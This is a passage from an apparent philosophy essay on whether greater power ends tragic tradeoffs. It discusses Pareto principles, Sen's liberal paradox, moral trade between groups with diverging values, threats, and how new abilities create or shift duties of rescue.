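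Hedden and Muñoz also show that the wording of the test matters. A common argument for Strong Pareto is that if A is better than B in one way and not worse in any other, nobody can object to choosing A. But "not worse" is weaker than "at least as good", because two things may be so different that neither is better and they are not equal either. Suppose that this is true of a life as a philosophy professor and a life as a journalist, and compare three options for three people, in an example they adapt from Caspar Hare:

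| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Journalist | Philosopher, slightly better life | Philosopher |
| Person 2 | Philosopher | Journalist | Philosopher, slightly better life |
| Person 3 | Philosopher, slightly better life | Philosopher | Journalist |

Option A is better than B for the third person and not worse for the other two. Likewise, B is better than C for the first person, and C is better than A for the second, with neither being worse for anyone else. If being better for someone and worse for nobody were enough to make an option better overall, A would be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Hedden and Muñoz therefore reject that version of the Pareto principle and keep Strong Pareto, which doesn't rank these options.

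The usual definition of a Pareto improvement, which Drexler shares, only requires that nobody is worse off. This is a problem because a thousandfold expansion would probably change people's work, homes and communities so much that many new lives would be neither better nor worse than the old ones, nor equal to them. The change could then leave nobody worse off without being an improvement overall. Drexler sets aside the disruption such technology would bring, and says his argument does not depend on whether the future as a whole would be preferable to the present.

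Plural values also help to explain moral remainder. Hedden and Muñoz note that a sign of two separate dimensions is that a person can regret something about her choice even though the option she chose was not worse overall. More resources may provide an option so much better overall that anyone would choose it. But if that option is worse on some dimension that matters, there may still be something to regret, and if that dimension is grave, the choice may still be tragic.

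### Sen's two readers

Respecting people's rights can even require passing up a change that everybody wants. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that the Pareto principle can conflict with a very modest form of individual liberty. His example has two people, Lewd and Prude, and one controversial novel, *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. There are three possibilities:

- *x*: Prude reads the book.
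- *y*: Lewd reads the book.
- *z*: Nobody reads it.

Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have it go unread, so he ranks the options *x*, *y*, *z*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it, so he ranks them *z*, *x*, *y*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out how the conflict arises when a planner tries to rank the three possibilities by how good they are for society:

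1. Whether Lewd reads the book should be up to Lewd. He prefers reading it to leaving it unread, so *y* is better than *z*.
2. Whether Prude reads the book should be up to Prude. He prefers not to read it, so *z* is better than *x*.
3. Both of them prefer *x* to *y*. By the Pareto principle, *x* is better than *y*.

So *x* is better than *y*, which is better than *z*, which is better than *x*. Whatever the planner picks, another option is better. If the planner respects both men's rights, Lewd reads the book, although both would prefer Prude to read it.

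Sen's theorem generalises this. No rule for ranking social outcomes can satisfy all four of the following conditions:

- It works for any preferences people might have.
- It never ranks outcomes in a circle.
- It follows the Pareto principle.
- It gives at least two people the final say over at least one pair of outcomes each.

Extra resources would not end this conflict, because it comes from what the two men want for each other. With a second copy of the novel, both could read it, but Prude would still be entitled to refuse, and Lewd would still end up as the only reader. The lifeguard's conflict is different because a boat could end it.

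One reply is that Prude and Lewd both have meddlesome preferences, and the problem would not arise if people cared only about their own reading. The conflict then depends on people's attitudes rather than their means. Other critics say that Sen misdescribes rights. In their view, a right to read lets a person choose whether to open the book but does not settle which outcome is better for society. In his later reply to critics of *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen points out that an objection to his definition of liberalism does not refute the theorem.

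The two men could also agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd will not. Both would prefer this, and since each would be giving up his right voluntarily, neither could complain that the other had violated it. This is an example of moral trade, in which people with different values make an exchange that each regards as an improvement. But Prude would have a strong incentive to skip chapters, and Lewd to borrow a copy in secret, so enforcing the deal might require someone to monitor what both men read in private.

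Sen's example is not tragic, because nobody's life depends on who reads a novel. But the same pattern could arise over something graver, such as whether a person accepts medical treatment that her religion forbids. Her family might care more about her decision than about anything they could buy, and making them all a thousand times richer would not change that.

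## How values can come apart as power grows

No amount of wealth would settle the disagreement between Prude and Lewd. Greater power could even make some people's values harder to reconcile, as William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. They think people agree about morality today partly because nobody can yet get much of what they ultimately value.

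### Agreement about what is useful

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that these goods help people pursue almost any goal. For example, hedonists think only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well, while preference theorists think what matters is whether people get what they want. Neither group regards health as good in itself, but sick people usually have less pleasure and get less of what they want, so both would vote to build a hospital.

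This agreement may not last once everyone is healthy and people can pursue their ultimate goals directly. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a life optimised for pleasure might come to resemble an undifferentiated state of bliss, with few meaningful preferences left. A life optimised for satisfying preferences might instead be full of demanding projects, many of them uncomfortable. Some made-up scores show how the disagreement grows:

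| Life | Pleasure | Satisfied preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated illness | 10 | 10 |
| Good health | 50 | 50 |
| Optimised for pleasure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Optimised for preferences | 40 | 1,000 |

When the only possible change is to cure the illness, the hedonist and the preference theorist make the same choice. Once the last two lives become possible, each thinks the other's ideal is worse than ordinary good health. They disagreed all along, but their disagreement didn't affect what they chose until they had more options.

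MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine two groups that each list the improvements they want, in order of priority. Both lists might start with curing easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty. Eventually the groups run out of shared items, and following one list to the end rules out the best futures on the other.

The shared items include many of the losses that make choices tragic now, such as early death and destitution. People could therefore use greater power to end most of today's tragic tradeoffs before their ideals diverged. The relocation thesis depends on whether the later disagreements would involve equally grave losses.

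### Would more reflection bring people together?

People might still converge on the same values if they had more time and better advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt it, partly because some of today's agreement comes from pressure to conform. For example, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

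MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after 100 miles. In a footnote, they model reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time, so views one unit apart after a year would be about ten units apart after a century.

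The model leaves out any tendency for good arguments to draw people towards the same view. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that if there are objective moral facts, people are more likely to reach the same beliefs. But the correct view might seem so alien that few would want to act on it. If there are no such facts, they see little reason to expect agreement on details. Even two utilitarians who want to maximise pleasure could disagree about which experiences are best.

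*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critique of the series that includes the essay, objects to the series' assumption that people would discover the correct moral view through reflection. The objection is fair, but it gives no reason to expect convergence. Highly capable AI advisers could correct the factual mistakes and faulty reasoning that cause some moral disagreements. However, people might choose advisers who share their assumptions, as politicians often do now. Divergence is therefore plausible, though nobody has shown that it will happen.

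### How moral trade works

People with different values can still cooperate by making moral trades, like the deal Prude and Lewd could strike over the novel. In an example from Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015), Victoria cares most about animals, while Paul cares about global poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they value more.

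Trade can work even when people are on opposite sides of an issue. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support.

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this idea to the far future. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of their companion essay, describes a "common-sense utopia" as a society of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live as they like. Suppose most people would be satisfied with this, but a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible and could use every galaxy to produce it. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the utilitarians all the other galaxies within reach.

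To see what each group gains, suppose there are 1,000 galaxies. The majority starts with nine-tenths of each, and the utilitarians with the remaining tenth. The majority cares only about how much of the Milky Way it controls, while the utilitarians value every galaxy equally.

| Arrangement | Majority gets | Utilitarians get |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 90% of what it wants | 10% of what they want |
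| Trade | 100% | 99.9% |

The utilitarians give up a tenth of one galaxy and receive nine-tenths of 999 others. The majority loses nothing it wanted.

The trade is less attractive if the majority cares about what happens elsewhere. For example, the utilitarians might produce the most happiness by creating minds with no friends or freedom, which the majority might find repugnant. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes someone who might need only their own "neck of the woods" to be as they want it, provided that the rest of the future contains nothing they find morally repugnant.

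A moral trade can also harm someone who has no part in it. Ord says a trade is guaranteed to improve things only in the view of the people who make it. The animals in his first example benefit because Victoria cares about them. If nobody did, the animals would have nothing to offer Paul in exchange for their lives. A trade can therefore settle a dispute between two groups while leaving a third party's serious claim unmet.

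Ord identifies two kinds of trust that moral trade requires. Victoria has to trust that Paul is keeping his agreement not to eat meat, and that he would not have given it up anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make reliable contracts possible, which would help with the first problem. The second is harder, because a contract can't establish what Paul would have done without it. He might even start eating more meat so that someone will pay him to stop.

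### Why some groups gain little from trade

MacAskill and Moorhouse call two groups' views resource-compatible when both groups can get most of what they want from the same resources. For example, if one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Such a society is a hybrid good, something that people with different values can all regard as valuable.

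Suppose each group owns one galaxy and gets a value of 1 from using it entirely for its own ideal. If a hybrid good gives each group a fraction *h* of that value per galaxy, then using both galaxies for the hybrid gives each group 2*h*. That beats working separately only if

2*h* > 1, or *h* > 0.5.

If *h* is 0.9, each group gets 1.8. But if the best way to create bliss is very different from the best way to create wisdom, *h* might be only 0.1. Each group would then get 0.2 and would do better on its own.

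MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this problem when both groups' views are linear in resources, meaning that twice the resources can produce twice the value. Unlike the majority in the Milky Way example, a group with a linear view never has galaxies to spare. If both groups value all galaxies equally, they gain nothing by swapping them. A hybrid good could still help, but each group probably has a very specific idea of the best use of a galaxy, so a compromise would give both much less than their own ideal.

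Similar values don't necessarily make trade easier. In another of their examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, and no activity counts as worshipping both. Either could probably gain more by trading with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

Great wealth might make linear views more common. Drexler's argument for sharing relies on extra resources mattering less as people get richer. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that once people have met their easily satisfied needs, they may turn to goals with no natural limit. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies. Wealth also wouldn't necessarily make people generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth but give away only about $50 billion. They treat this as weak evidence, because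 people who are millions of times richer might behave differently.

### A small shared concern

Even a perfect hybrid good can at most double what two equally rich groups with linear views achieve. A follow-up, Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), describes a kind of trade that could bring much larger gains when people have different main goals but also share a weaker one.

In its example, a million people each own a galaxy. Everyone would most like to fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, which are worthless to everyone else. They would all also place some value on flourishing civilisations, but only a thousandth as much. Let one galaxy of flourishing civilisations be worth 1 to each person:

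- If everyone makes simulations of themselves, each person gets 1,000.
- If everyone creates flourishing civilisations, each person gets 1,000,000.

Cooperation makes everyone a thousand times better off by their own standards. But someone who made simulations while the others kept the agreement would get 1,000 + 999,999 = 1,000,999, slightly more than they would by keeping it too. Everyone therefore has a reason to cheat, and if they all do, they are back at 1,000.

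A government could solve this problem by taxing people to pay for the shared goal. Forethought was initially hopeful about voluntary contracts but found the incentive to cheat surprisingly hard to remove. Its conclusions also depend on what people want. People might share no goals, share a bad one such as sadism, or spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on the common goal however cheap it becomes. Still, the example shows that people with very different values can cooperate if they have some worthwhile concern in common.

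### How threats could undo the gains

People with different values can also exploit what others care about. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he gives in, he loses resources he could have put to good use, and if he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, he is likely to think the world would have been better if Alice had never existed.

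Greater power lets Alice threaten more animals, and this harms Bob even if he pays her and she mistreats none of them. It can also give him a tragic tradeoff. If he was going to spend the money on medicine for people who will otherwise die, he now has to abandon either the patients or the animals, although his values did not conflict before she threatened him.

A few threats could do enormous damage if carried out. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a future in which people use 1 percent of all resources to carry out the worst threats they can. If good and bad outcomes count equally and the other 99 percent of resources produce good ones, the total is 99 − 1 = 98, only 2 points below the maximum. But if bad outcomes count a hundred times as much, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than nothing.

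Laws against blackmail and extortion already forbid some threats, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that groups with very different values could agree on a legal system that reliably prevented the rest. They say they have not studied the problem closely. Researchers publish little about it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

### Concentrated power and majority bans

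Moral trade also requires people with different values to have something to bargain with. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if a tiny group holds all the power, the correct moral view is less likely to have a supporter among them. Commenting on *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), their summary of the essay, a reader called OscarD points out that a small group could also contain an unusually large share of people with the right view. Concentration is still bad on average because the first tenth of the world's power can achieve much more through trade than each later tenth.

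Suppose a tenth of all people hold the correct view. If everyone has equal power, these people might use trade to achieve 80 percent of what they want. If one randomly chosen person rules instead, there is a 10 percent chance that the ruler holds the correct view and achieves all of it. If any other ruler would ignore the correct view, the expected result is only 10 percent. OscarD adds that real rulers might do worse than random ones, because people who seek power tend to have worse values.

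Spreading power widely does not guarantee trade, since a majority could ban something that matters only to a minority. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with rich countries' bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs. Some people value these drugs highly, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think the drugs are arguably not very harmful to society. In the galaxies example, the majority might outlaw the utilitarians' way of life everywhere, even in galaxies it had no use for. But a ban can also protect someone with a serious moral claim. If the minority wanted to create conscious beings as servants, the majority would have good reason to stop it.

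Goldstein and Salib are more hopeful about institutions. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), they argue that MacAskill and Moorhouse, like other writers on the far future, underestimate markets and democracy. Whoever first claims a resource need not control it forever, because trade can move it to people who value it more and governments can break up monopolies. The United States broke up Standard Oil, and neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Goldstein and Salib also imagine a federation of many mostly self-governing planets, where a ban on one planet would leave people elsewhere free to live differently.

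Goldstein and Salib's historical examples show that early advantages can fade, but a federation may not be able to protect everyone. If planets mostly govern themselves, a government that mistreats its own citizens is harder to stop. Markets also respond to what people can pay, and someone with a serious claim may have no money. Goldstein and Salib recommend taxes and transfers to address unequal wealth, but these would help people in need only if they counted as citizens or voters cared about them.

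### Is a disagreement the same as a dilemma?

A hedonist may be deeply disappointed if other people fill the galaxies with demanding projects, but she doesn't face a moral dilemma. Other people are stopping her from promoting pleasure, which she thinks she ought to do, but she has no other duty that conflicts with that one. A government with serious duties both to hedonists and to the people pursuing those projects might face a dilemma, as might a mediator who had made promises to both groups.

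Falling short of an ideal isn't always tragic either. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure how good a future is against the best one humanity could feasibly reach. The common-sense utopia could score close to zero on that scale even if nobody in it faced a tragic tradeoff. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse stresses that the joy and freedom in such a future would still be real. A total utilitarian could reply that failing to create trillions of happy people would be an immense loss. But those people would never exist, so nobody's claim would go unmet. The loss could be as grave as a drowning only if a loss can be grave when nobody suffers it.

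The same divergence can become a problem for one person if she is a pluralist, someone who thinks several things matter in themselves. Suppose a doctor believes that pleasure and satisfied preferences both matter, and her patient is in pain. Ordinary painkillers make the patient more comfortable and let her spend time with her grandchildren, as she wants to. Then a company invents a drug that would give the patient permanent bliss but remove her wish to see them. The doctor now has to choose between two values she could previously serve together.

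The pluralist's problem differs from that of a doctor who is sure that only one of the two matters but doesn't know which. Greater moral knowledge could settle that doctor's question, but it would not help the pluralist if she is right that both matter.

Someone with several values can sometimes do what Ord calls intrapersonal moral trade. In his example, Alex wants to fly from Boston to Paris but worries about climate change. He decides to fly and pay to offset twice the carbon his flight emits, which he thinks is better for both him and the climate than staying home. The doctor could make a similar improvement if she found a drug that increased her patient's pleasure without weakening the patient's other wishes.

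A pluralist weighing her own values doesn't face the cheating and threats that can arise when groups bargain. But each group can compare an offer with what it would get if it refused to trade. Ord notes that a person uncertain between moral theories has no such default option, and the same seems true of a pluralist. Her resources aren't already divided among her values, so she has to decide how much each should get.

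More resources could help her if she cares only about how much of each value the world contains. She could fill one galaxy with blissful lives and another with ambitious projects. That would not be enough if she thought every person had a serious claim to both pleasure and ambitious projects, because people in the first galaxy would have no projects and those in the second might have little pleasure.

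Whether the doctor's choice is tragic depends on what she owes her patient. If ordinary painkillers keep the patient comfortable, the doctor can refuse to prescribe the new drug without failing in any serious duty, since nobody is owed permanent bliss. If nothing else relieves severe pain, she must either leave the patient in agony or take away the patient's love for her grandchildren. A better painkiller would dissolve that conflict. But if the doctor thought she owed her patient as much of each value as possible, even the better painkiller would not be enough, because more bliss would still mean fewer of the wishes that shape the patient's life.

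## How new abilities create new duties

The doctor had to decide about permanent bliss only because a company had invented a drug that could provide it. New abilities can bring duties as well as decisions. A man who cannot swim has no duty to go in after a drowning child, although he should shout for help. If he becomes a strong swimmer, he may have that duty.

"Ought" implies "can" only partly explains this. It rules out duties that a person cannot meet, but it doesn't mean that people must do whatever they can. The rest of the explanation has to come from a moral principle about helping. Muñoz's *Exploitation and Effective Altruism* discusses one proposed by the philosopher Joe Horton. Roughly, it is wrong not to spare someone a significant harm when one can do so without burdening anyone or breaking a moral constraint. The swimming lessons make this principle apply to the man on the beach.

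Philosophers who reject the principle that "ought" implies "can" could instead say that the man always had a duty to save the child and that his inability excused him. The lessons would then remove an excuse rather than create a duty. On either description, he would be blameworthy for staying on the sand only if he had taken the lessons.

### A model of capacity and need

A simple model illustrates how such duties can conflict. Suppose N people will drown unless a lifeguard saves them. Their claims are equally strong, and she can save up to k of them without sacrificing much herself.

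- When k = 0, she can save nobody. If "ought" implies "can", she has no duty to rescue anyone.
- When k is at least 1 but less than N, she could save any one of them but not all of them. Their claims conflict, and N − k of them go unmet.
- When k = N, she can save everyone, and the conflict ends.

With ten swimmers, the conflict begins when the rescuer becomes able to save one person and ends only when she can save all ten. As she becomes able to save more people, the number of deaths falls steadily, but her choice gets more complicated before it gets simpler. She has 10 people to choose from if she can save one, 252 possible groups if she can save five, and 10 possible groups if she can save nine.

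As with the two swimmers, she faces a moral dilemma if she owes each person a rescue, but not if her only duty is to save as many as she can. She faces a tragic tradeoff in either case.

### When reach grows along with capacity

So far the number of people in need has stayed fixed. But only people the lifeguard could reach have a claim to be rescued, and greater capability often extends her reach. Suppose 1,000 people are in danger along a coast. Each boat the town buys brings ten more of them within reach but has room for only two.

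| Boats | Within reach (N) | Saved (k) | Unmet claims (N − k) | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 998 |
| 50 | 500 | 100 | 400 | 900 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 800 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Every boat reduces the number of deaths, but the first 100 boats increase the number of unmet claims because they bring more people within reach than they can save. After that, everyone in danger is within reach, so each further boat reduces the number of unmet claims, until the 500th ends the conflict.

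The conflict would never end if N always stayed ahead of k. That could happen if the population grew as fast as the fleet, or if the boats encouraged people to swim further out. Even then, the conflict could shrink. If N is always one more than k, the lifeguards always leave one person behind, which is one in ten when N is 10 but one in a thousand when N is 1,000. The seriousness of the new claims also matters. If the last boats only bring in people with cramp who could get back to shore by themselves, N has grown without making anyone's choice more tragic.

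For someone with money to spare, N is already very large. Millions of people die every year because they lack cheap medicine and other basic resources, and many people elsewhere could help. According to Muñoz's review of *The Rules of Rescue*, the philosopher Theron Pummer argues that the reasons to rescue strangers are no weaker when the strangers are far away or when the rescuer has already saved many others.

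It is less clear who has a claim to help when nobody knows who will receive it. Muñoz compares two lotteries. One gives Alan a 99 percent chance of being saved. The other picks two people at random from ten billion and gives them a 99 percent chance of both being saved. Pummer thinks there is more reason to choose the second, which will almost certainly save more lives. Muñoz replies that some philosophers measure a person's claim by how much the choice improves her chances, and nobody in the ten billion gains more than a tiny fraction of a percent. If those philosophers are right, the ability to save unknown people in a vast crowd may create weaker duties than the number of lives saved would suggest.

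### Lost excuses

In Danaher and Sætra's view, a car that lets a guest stop by two friends' parties can also complicate her life. She can no longer say that she couldn't get to both, and she may promise both friends that she will come, which would have been foolish without the car. Mobile phones remove an excuse in the same way, because not answering becomes a choice.

Being expected to answer isn't the same as owing an answer, because people can expect too much of each other. A friend who rings for a chat has little to complain about if nobody picks up. A friend who rings because she has been in a car crash has much more, and the same phone makes both calls possible. A real duty depends on what is at stake as well as on what the technology can do. (With dialysis machines and ventilators, it was patients' lives.)

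Even a technology that takes options away can weaken an excuse. Danaher and Sætra mention alcohol interlocks, which stop a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. A driver who has one fitted chooses in advance to give up the option of driving after drinking. If a driver knows he makes bad decisions when drunk and could easily have had an interlock fitted but didn't, "I was too drunk to think clearly" is a worse excuse than it was before interlocks were available.

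Personal sacrifice can also excuse someone from a duty, and greater capability can remove that excuse even when the act was already possible. Pummer holds that a person must save a stranger's life if she loses nothing by doing so, but may decline if she would lose something like her legs. On his account, the sacrifice prevents the reasons for the rescue from making it compulsory, though the rescue is just as good. If new equipment lets the rescuer keep her legs, she now has a duty to save the stranger, even though she could already have done so.

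Horton's principle about costless help can have the same result in business. In his example, Bob needs $1,000 for a medical procedure to save his eyesight. Most people would say that a stranger with $1,000 may keep it. But suppose Bob could do $1,000 worth of work for the stranger in decent conditions. The stranger would then break even, so by Horton's principle it would be wrong to keep the money and let Bob lose his sight. Muñoz accepts that the idea is important but points out that such a deal will not always be available. He adds that some people may reject the principle itself because they think a person may refuse to donate bone marrow even if she would be fully compensated.

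People can have more duties without having to give up more. Pummer thinks people have more freedom to decline to help as their sacrifices for others add up over a lifetime. Suppose, for illustration, that this freedom lets someone stop once she has given away $50,000. If saving a life costs $5,000, she has to save ten people. If better medicine cuts the cost to $500, she has to save a hundred, but she still gives up $50,000.

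### When a better option makes an old one wrong

A new ability can also change whether an act the agent could already perform is wrong. Suppose a building is about to collapse on two children. A passer-by can hold open a small gap, which will crush both her arms but let one child escape. Saving the child would be heroic but not required, because losing both arms is an enormous sacrifice.

Now suppose she is a little taller and can hold open a bigger gap, which would let both children escape. She would lose both arms whichever gap she opened. She may still decline to help, but if she opens only the small gap, she lets the second child die for no good reason, and that seems wrong. So the taller woman does wrong by doing what would have been heroic for the shorter one, who had no way to save the second child.

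Horton noticed that these judgments lead to a puzzle, which he called the All or Nothing Problem:

1. The taller woman may save neither child.
2. It is wrong for her to save only one.
3. If one option is permissible and another is wrong, a person ought to choose the permissible one rather than the wrong one.
4. So she ought to save neither child rather than only one.

Suppose she dislikes one of the children and is willing to save only the other. The conclusion would then discourage her from saving either child, and Horton doubts that the best moral view would do that. Yet the third line seems right in many other cases. For example, if someone may say something nice or nothing, but it would be wrong to say something nasty, she ought to say nothing rather than something nasty.

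Horton's own solution is to reject the first line for anyone who is willing to give up her arms. Since she is willing to save one child, she ought to save both, and if she won't do that, she ought to save one. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, raises two difficulties for this view. The first is that nobody who made a sacrifice for others would have gone beyond her duty, because anyone willing to make it would have been required to. The second is that if two people both kept their arms, one willing to give them up but not quite able to bring himself to, and the other never willing, Horton's view implies that only the more generous one did wrong.

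Pummer rejects the third line instead. He imagines a person who can press either of two buttons and will fall into a pit of red-hot coals whichever she presses. One button saves a hundred children, and the other saves the same hundred and also another child's foot. She is permitted to press neither, and it would be wrong to press the first, since the second would harm her no more. But it would be absurd to tell her that, if she isn't going to save the foot, she ought to let the hundred children die.

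Pummer answers that an act can be wrong and still be "conditionally permissible", meaning permissible given what the agent is not going to do. The taller woman ought to save both children or neither, but if she is not going to save both, she may save one or neither. If she could save three children with the same sacrifice, she ought to save all three or none, and if she is not going to save all three, she ought to save two or none. Each additional child she could save with the same sacrifice adds another way of saving too few.

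### Reasons and prerogatives

Pummer's answer fits the judgments, but it leaves open why the ability to save two children affects only one of the other options. Muñoz, in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, explains this by separating reasons, which count in favour of an act, from prerogatives, which only help to make an act permissible. A person has a prerogative to avoid serious harm to herself. He assigns illustrative weights:

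| | Save neither | Save one | Save both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Prerogatives | 10 | 0 | 0 |

An option is permissible if its reasons and prerogatives together are at least as strong as the reasons for each alternative. Saving neither scores 1 + 10 = 11, which is more than the 10 points of reasons for saving both, so it is permissible. Saving one scores only 5, so it is permissible when the only alternative is to save neither, which has 1 point of reasons in its favour, but not once she can save both.

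On this account, saving one child is still better than saving neither, but harder to justify. The prerogative allows her to keep her arms, but it doesn't justify saving only one child if she will lose them anyway. Seth Lazar and Christian Barry think the ability to save both creates a new moral reason against saving only one, which makes saving only one worse than saving neither. Muñoz replies that the weights can stay the same. The new option matters because she cannot justify saving one child instead of both.

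A new option can also make it wrong to do nothing. In a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm, a woman has promised to meet a friend for lunch but could instead save a stranger's life by making a great personal sacrifice. If her car has broken down and she cannot get to the restaurant, she may either save the stranger or stay at home. Once a mechanic fixes the car, she may keep her promise or break it to save the stranger, but she may no longer stay at home. She is allowed to avoid a great sacrifice, but keeping her promise does not require one.

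### An option that nobody should choose

In the collapsing building, the option that changes the others is a good one to take. Thornley (2024), in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, gives an example, called Expanded Non-Identity, in which it may not be. A couple can create Amy, whose life would be barely good, or Bobby, whose life would be wonderful. A third option is to create both with mediocre lives. The numbers are levels of wellbeing:

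| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Amy only | 1 | Never exists |
| Bobby only | Never exists | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

Some philosophers hold what Thornley calls a narrow person-affecting view. They think people may create someone with a good life but don't have to. They also think a couple choosing between creating only Amy and creating only Bobby may choose either, since Amy would have no better life if they chose Bobby.

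Suppose a fertility clinic then makes it possible to have both children. If it is still permissible to have Amy alone, the couple may give her a life at level 1 when she could have had one at level 10 and Bobby could also have had a good life. If it is permissible to have both, they may reduce Bobby's life from level 100 to level 10 to add a mediocre life for Amy. If the only permissible choice is to have Bobby alone, the clinic has made it wrong to have Amy alone by offering a treatment that would also be wrong to use.

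Thornley finds all three results implausible and treats them as evidence against the narrow view. But Muñoz's method of comparing options in pairs allows the last result. If having both defeats having Amy alone, and having Bobby alone defeats having both, then having Bobby alone is the only undefeated option. Because of the clinic, the couple can no longer defend choosing Amy alone by saying that she could not have had a better life.

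One reader objected that the example treats Amy and Bobby, who are hypothetical, as if they already existed. Thornley redescribed the choice as one between two pairs of sperm and egg, and argued that the same three results follow. A stronger reason for caution is that people who think the couple should have chosen Bobby from the start will see no change in what is permissible. The collapsing building example is better evidence that new options can change what is permissible, because it doesn't depend on a disputed view about creating people.

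Thornley also concludes that, other things being equal, people are required to create others who would have good lives. If so, a growing ability to support new lives could add duties indefinitely. Only 1,000 people on the coast were in danger, but the number of people who could exist has no obvious limit. "Other things being equal" excludes many real cases, though, because raising children is costly. And if the couple never has Bobby, nobody exists whose claim they have failed to meet.

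### When does a new ability create a dilemma?

None of these shifts in permission is a moral dilemma, since the agent always has a permissible option, even when a new ability makes an old choice wrong. The taller woman can save both children or neither without doing wrong, and the person with the repaired car can go to lunch. Muñoz shows that the comparisons between options in his cases never form a cycle, so there is always at least one option that no other defeats.

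A dilemma requires two conflicting duties. Suppose a surgeon has promised to spend the night with her dying father at his house in the country, where there is no telephone. If a patient at her hospital needs an operation that only she can perform, she cannot know about it, so she has no duty to leave. But if she buys a mobile phone and the hospital calls, she cannot both keep her promise and save the patient.

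The phone has given the surgeon a second duty, but not the means to meet both. Most people would probably say she should go to the hospital. If the promise to her father no longer binds her once a life is at stake, she has no dilemma, but he may still die alone, which is a grave loss. If the promise still binds her, she faces a dilemma that did not exist before she bought the phone. Either way, a second surgeon on call would dissolve the conflict, because she could stay with her father while the other surgeon operated.

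### Is a burdened rescuer still making progress?

However, a rescuer with more duties may also be saving more people. In the table of boats, lifeguards with 100 boats leave 800 claims unmet but save 200 people who would otherwise have drowned. Reducing the number of unmet claims would not justify sinking the boats.

The number of unmet claims is also a poor measure of how well a rescuer is doing. Suppose the town has ten boats, which can save 20 people. If the boats can operate only in one bay, where 20 people are in danger, the lifeguards save all of them and face no conflict. If the boats can travel along the coast and reach any of 100 people, the lifeguards save 20 and leave 80 claims unmet. In both cases 980 people die. If the boats can leave the bay, the lifeguards can't excuse themselves from the claims outside it by choosing to stay.

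This reply doesn't show that tragic choices will end, though, because rescuers could save more people and still always have to leave some behind, as the relocation thesis predicts. But that prediction fails on a coast where 1,000 people are in danger, since 500 boats are enough to save them all.

A new ability can also leave someone worse off. Suppose a rescuer can save either Ann or Ben and decides by tossing a coin. Then she gets a larger boat and can save either Ann alone or both Ben and Carl. Pummer thinks she must now save Ben and Carl, because the reasons to save them together outweigh the reason to save Ann. The number of people saved rises from one to two, but Ann's chance of survival falls from a half to zero. Some philosophers think the rescuer may still toss the coin, which would keep Ann's chance at a half and save one and a half people on average. Pummer thinks she could still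 choose Ann if the larger boat let her save only Carl's finger in addition to Ben's life.

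## When having the option is itself a burden

Ann loses her chance of rescue because the rescuer uses the larger boat. An option can also harm people when nobody uses it, because others may behave differently once they know it exists.

This can seem impossible. Suppose an option would make someone better off by an amount *v*, or worse off if *v* is negative. If she never makes mistakes, she will use it only when *v* is above zero, so having it is worth

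max(0, *v*),

which is never negative. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin attacked this reasoning in *Is more choice better than less?* (1988), an essay that first appeared in 1982. Velleman (1992), in *Against the Right to Die*, retells Dworkin's example of a night cashier who is able to open the shop's safe. That ability makes him a target for robbers, and when one points a gun at him, opening the safe is the right choice. He would still have been better off if he had never been able to open it. The formula goes wrong because it assumes that a person who leaves an option unused is in the same position as someone who never had it.

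### What more choice costs the chooser

Annegarn's *Parental Responsibility, Autonomy and Genetic Enhancement* applies Dworkin's argument to parents who may one day be able to improve their children's genes. Deciding would take effort, since they would have to learn what the procedure does and work out whether they think it is right. Parents who said no straight away could skip the technical reading but would still have to live with the decision.

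They would also become responsible for something that used to be a matter of luck. Dworkin writes of choice in general that "my failure to choose now counts against me."

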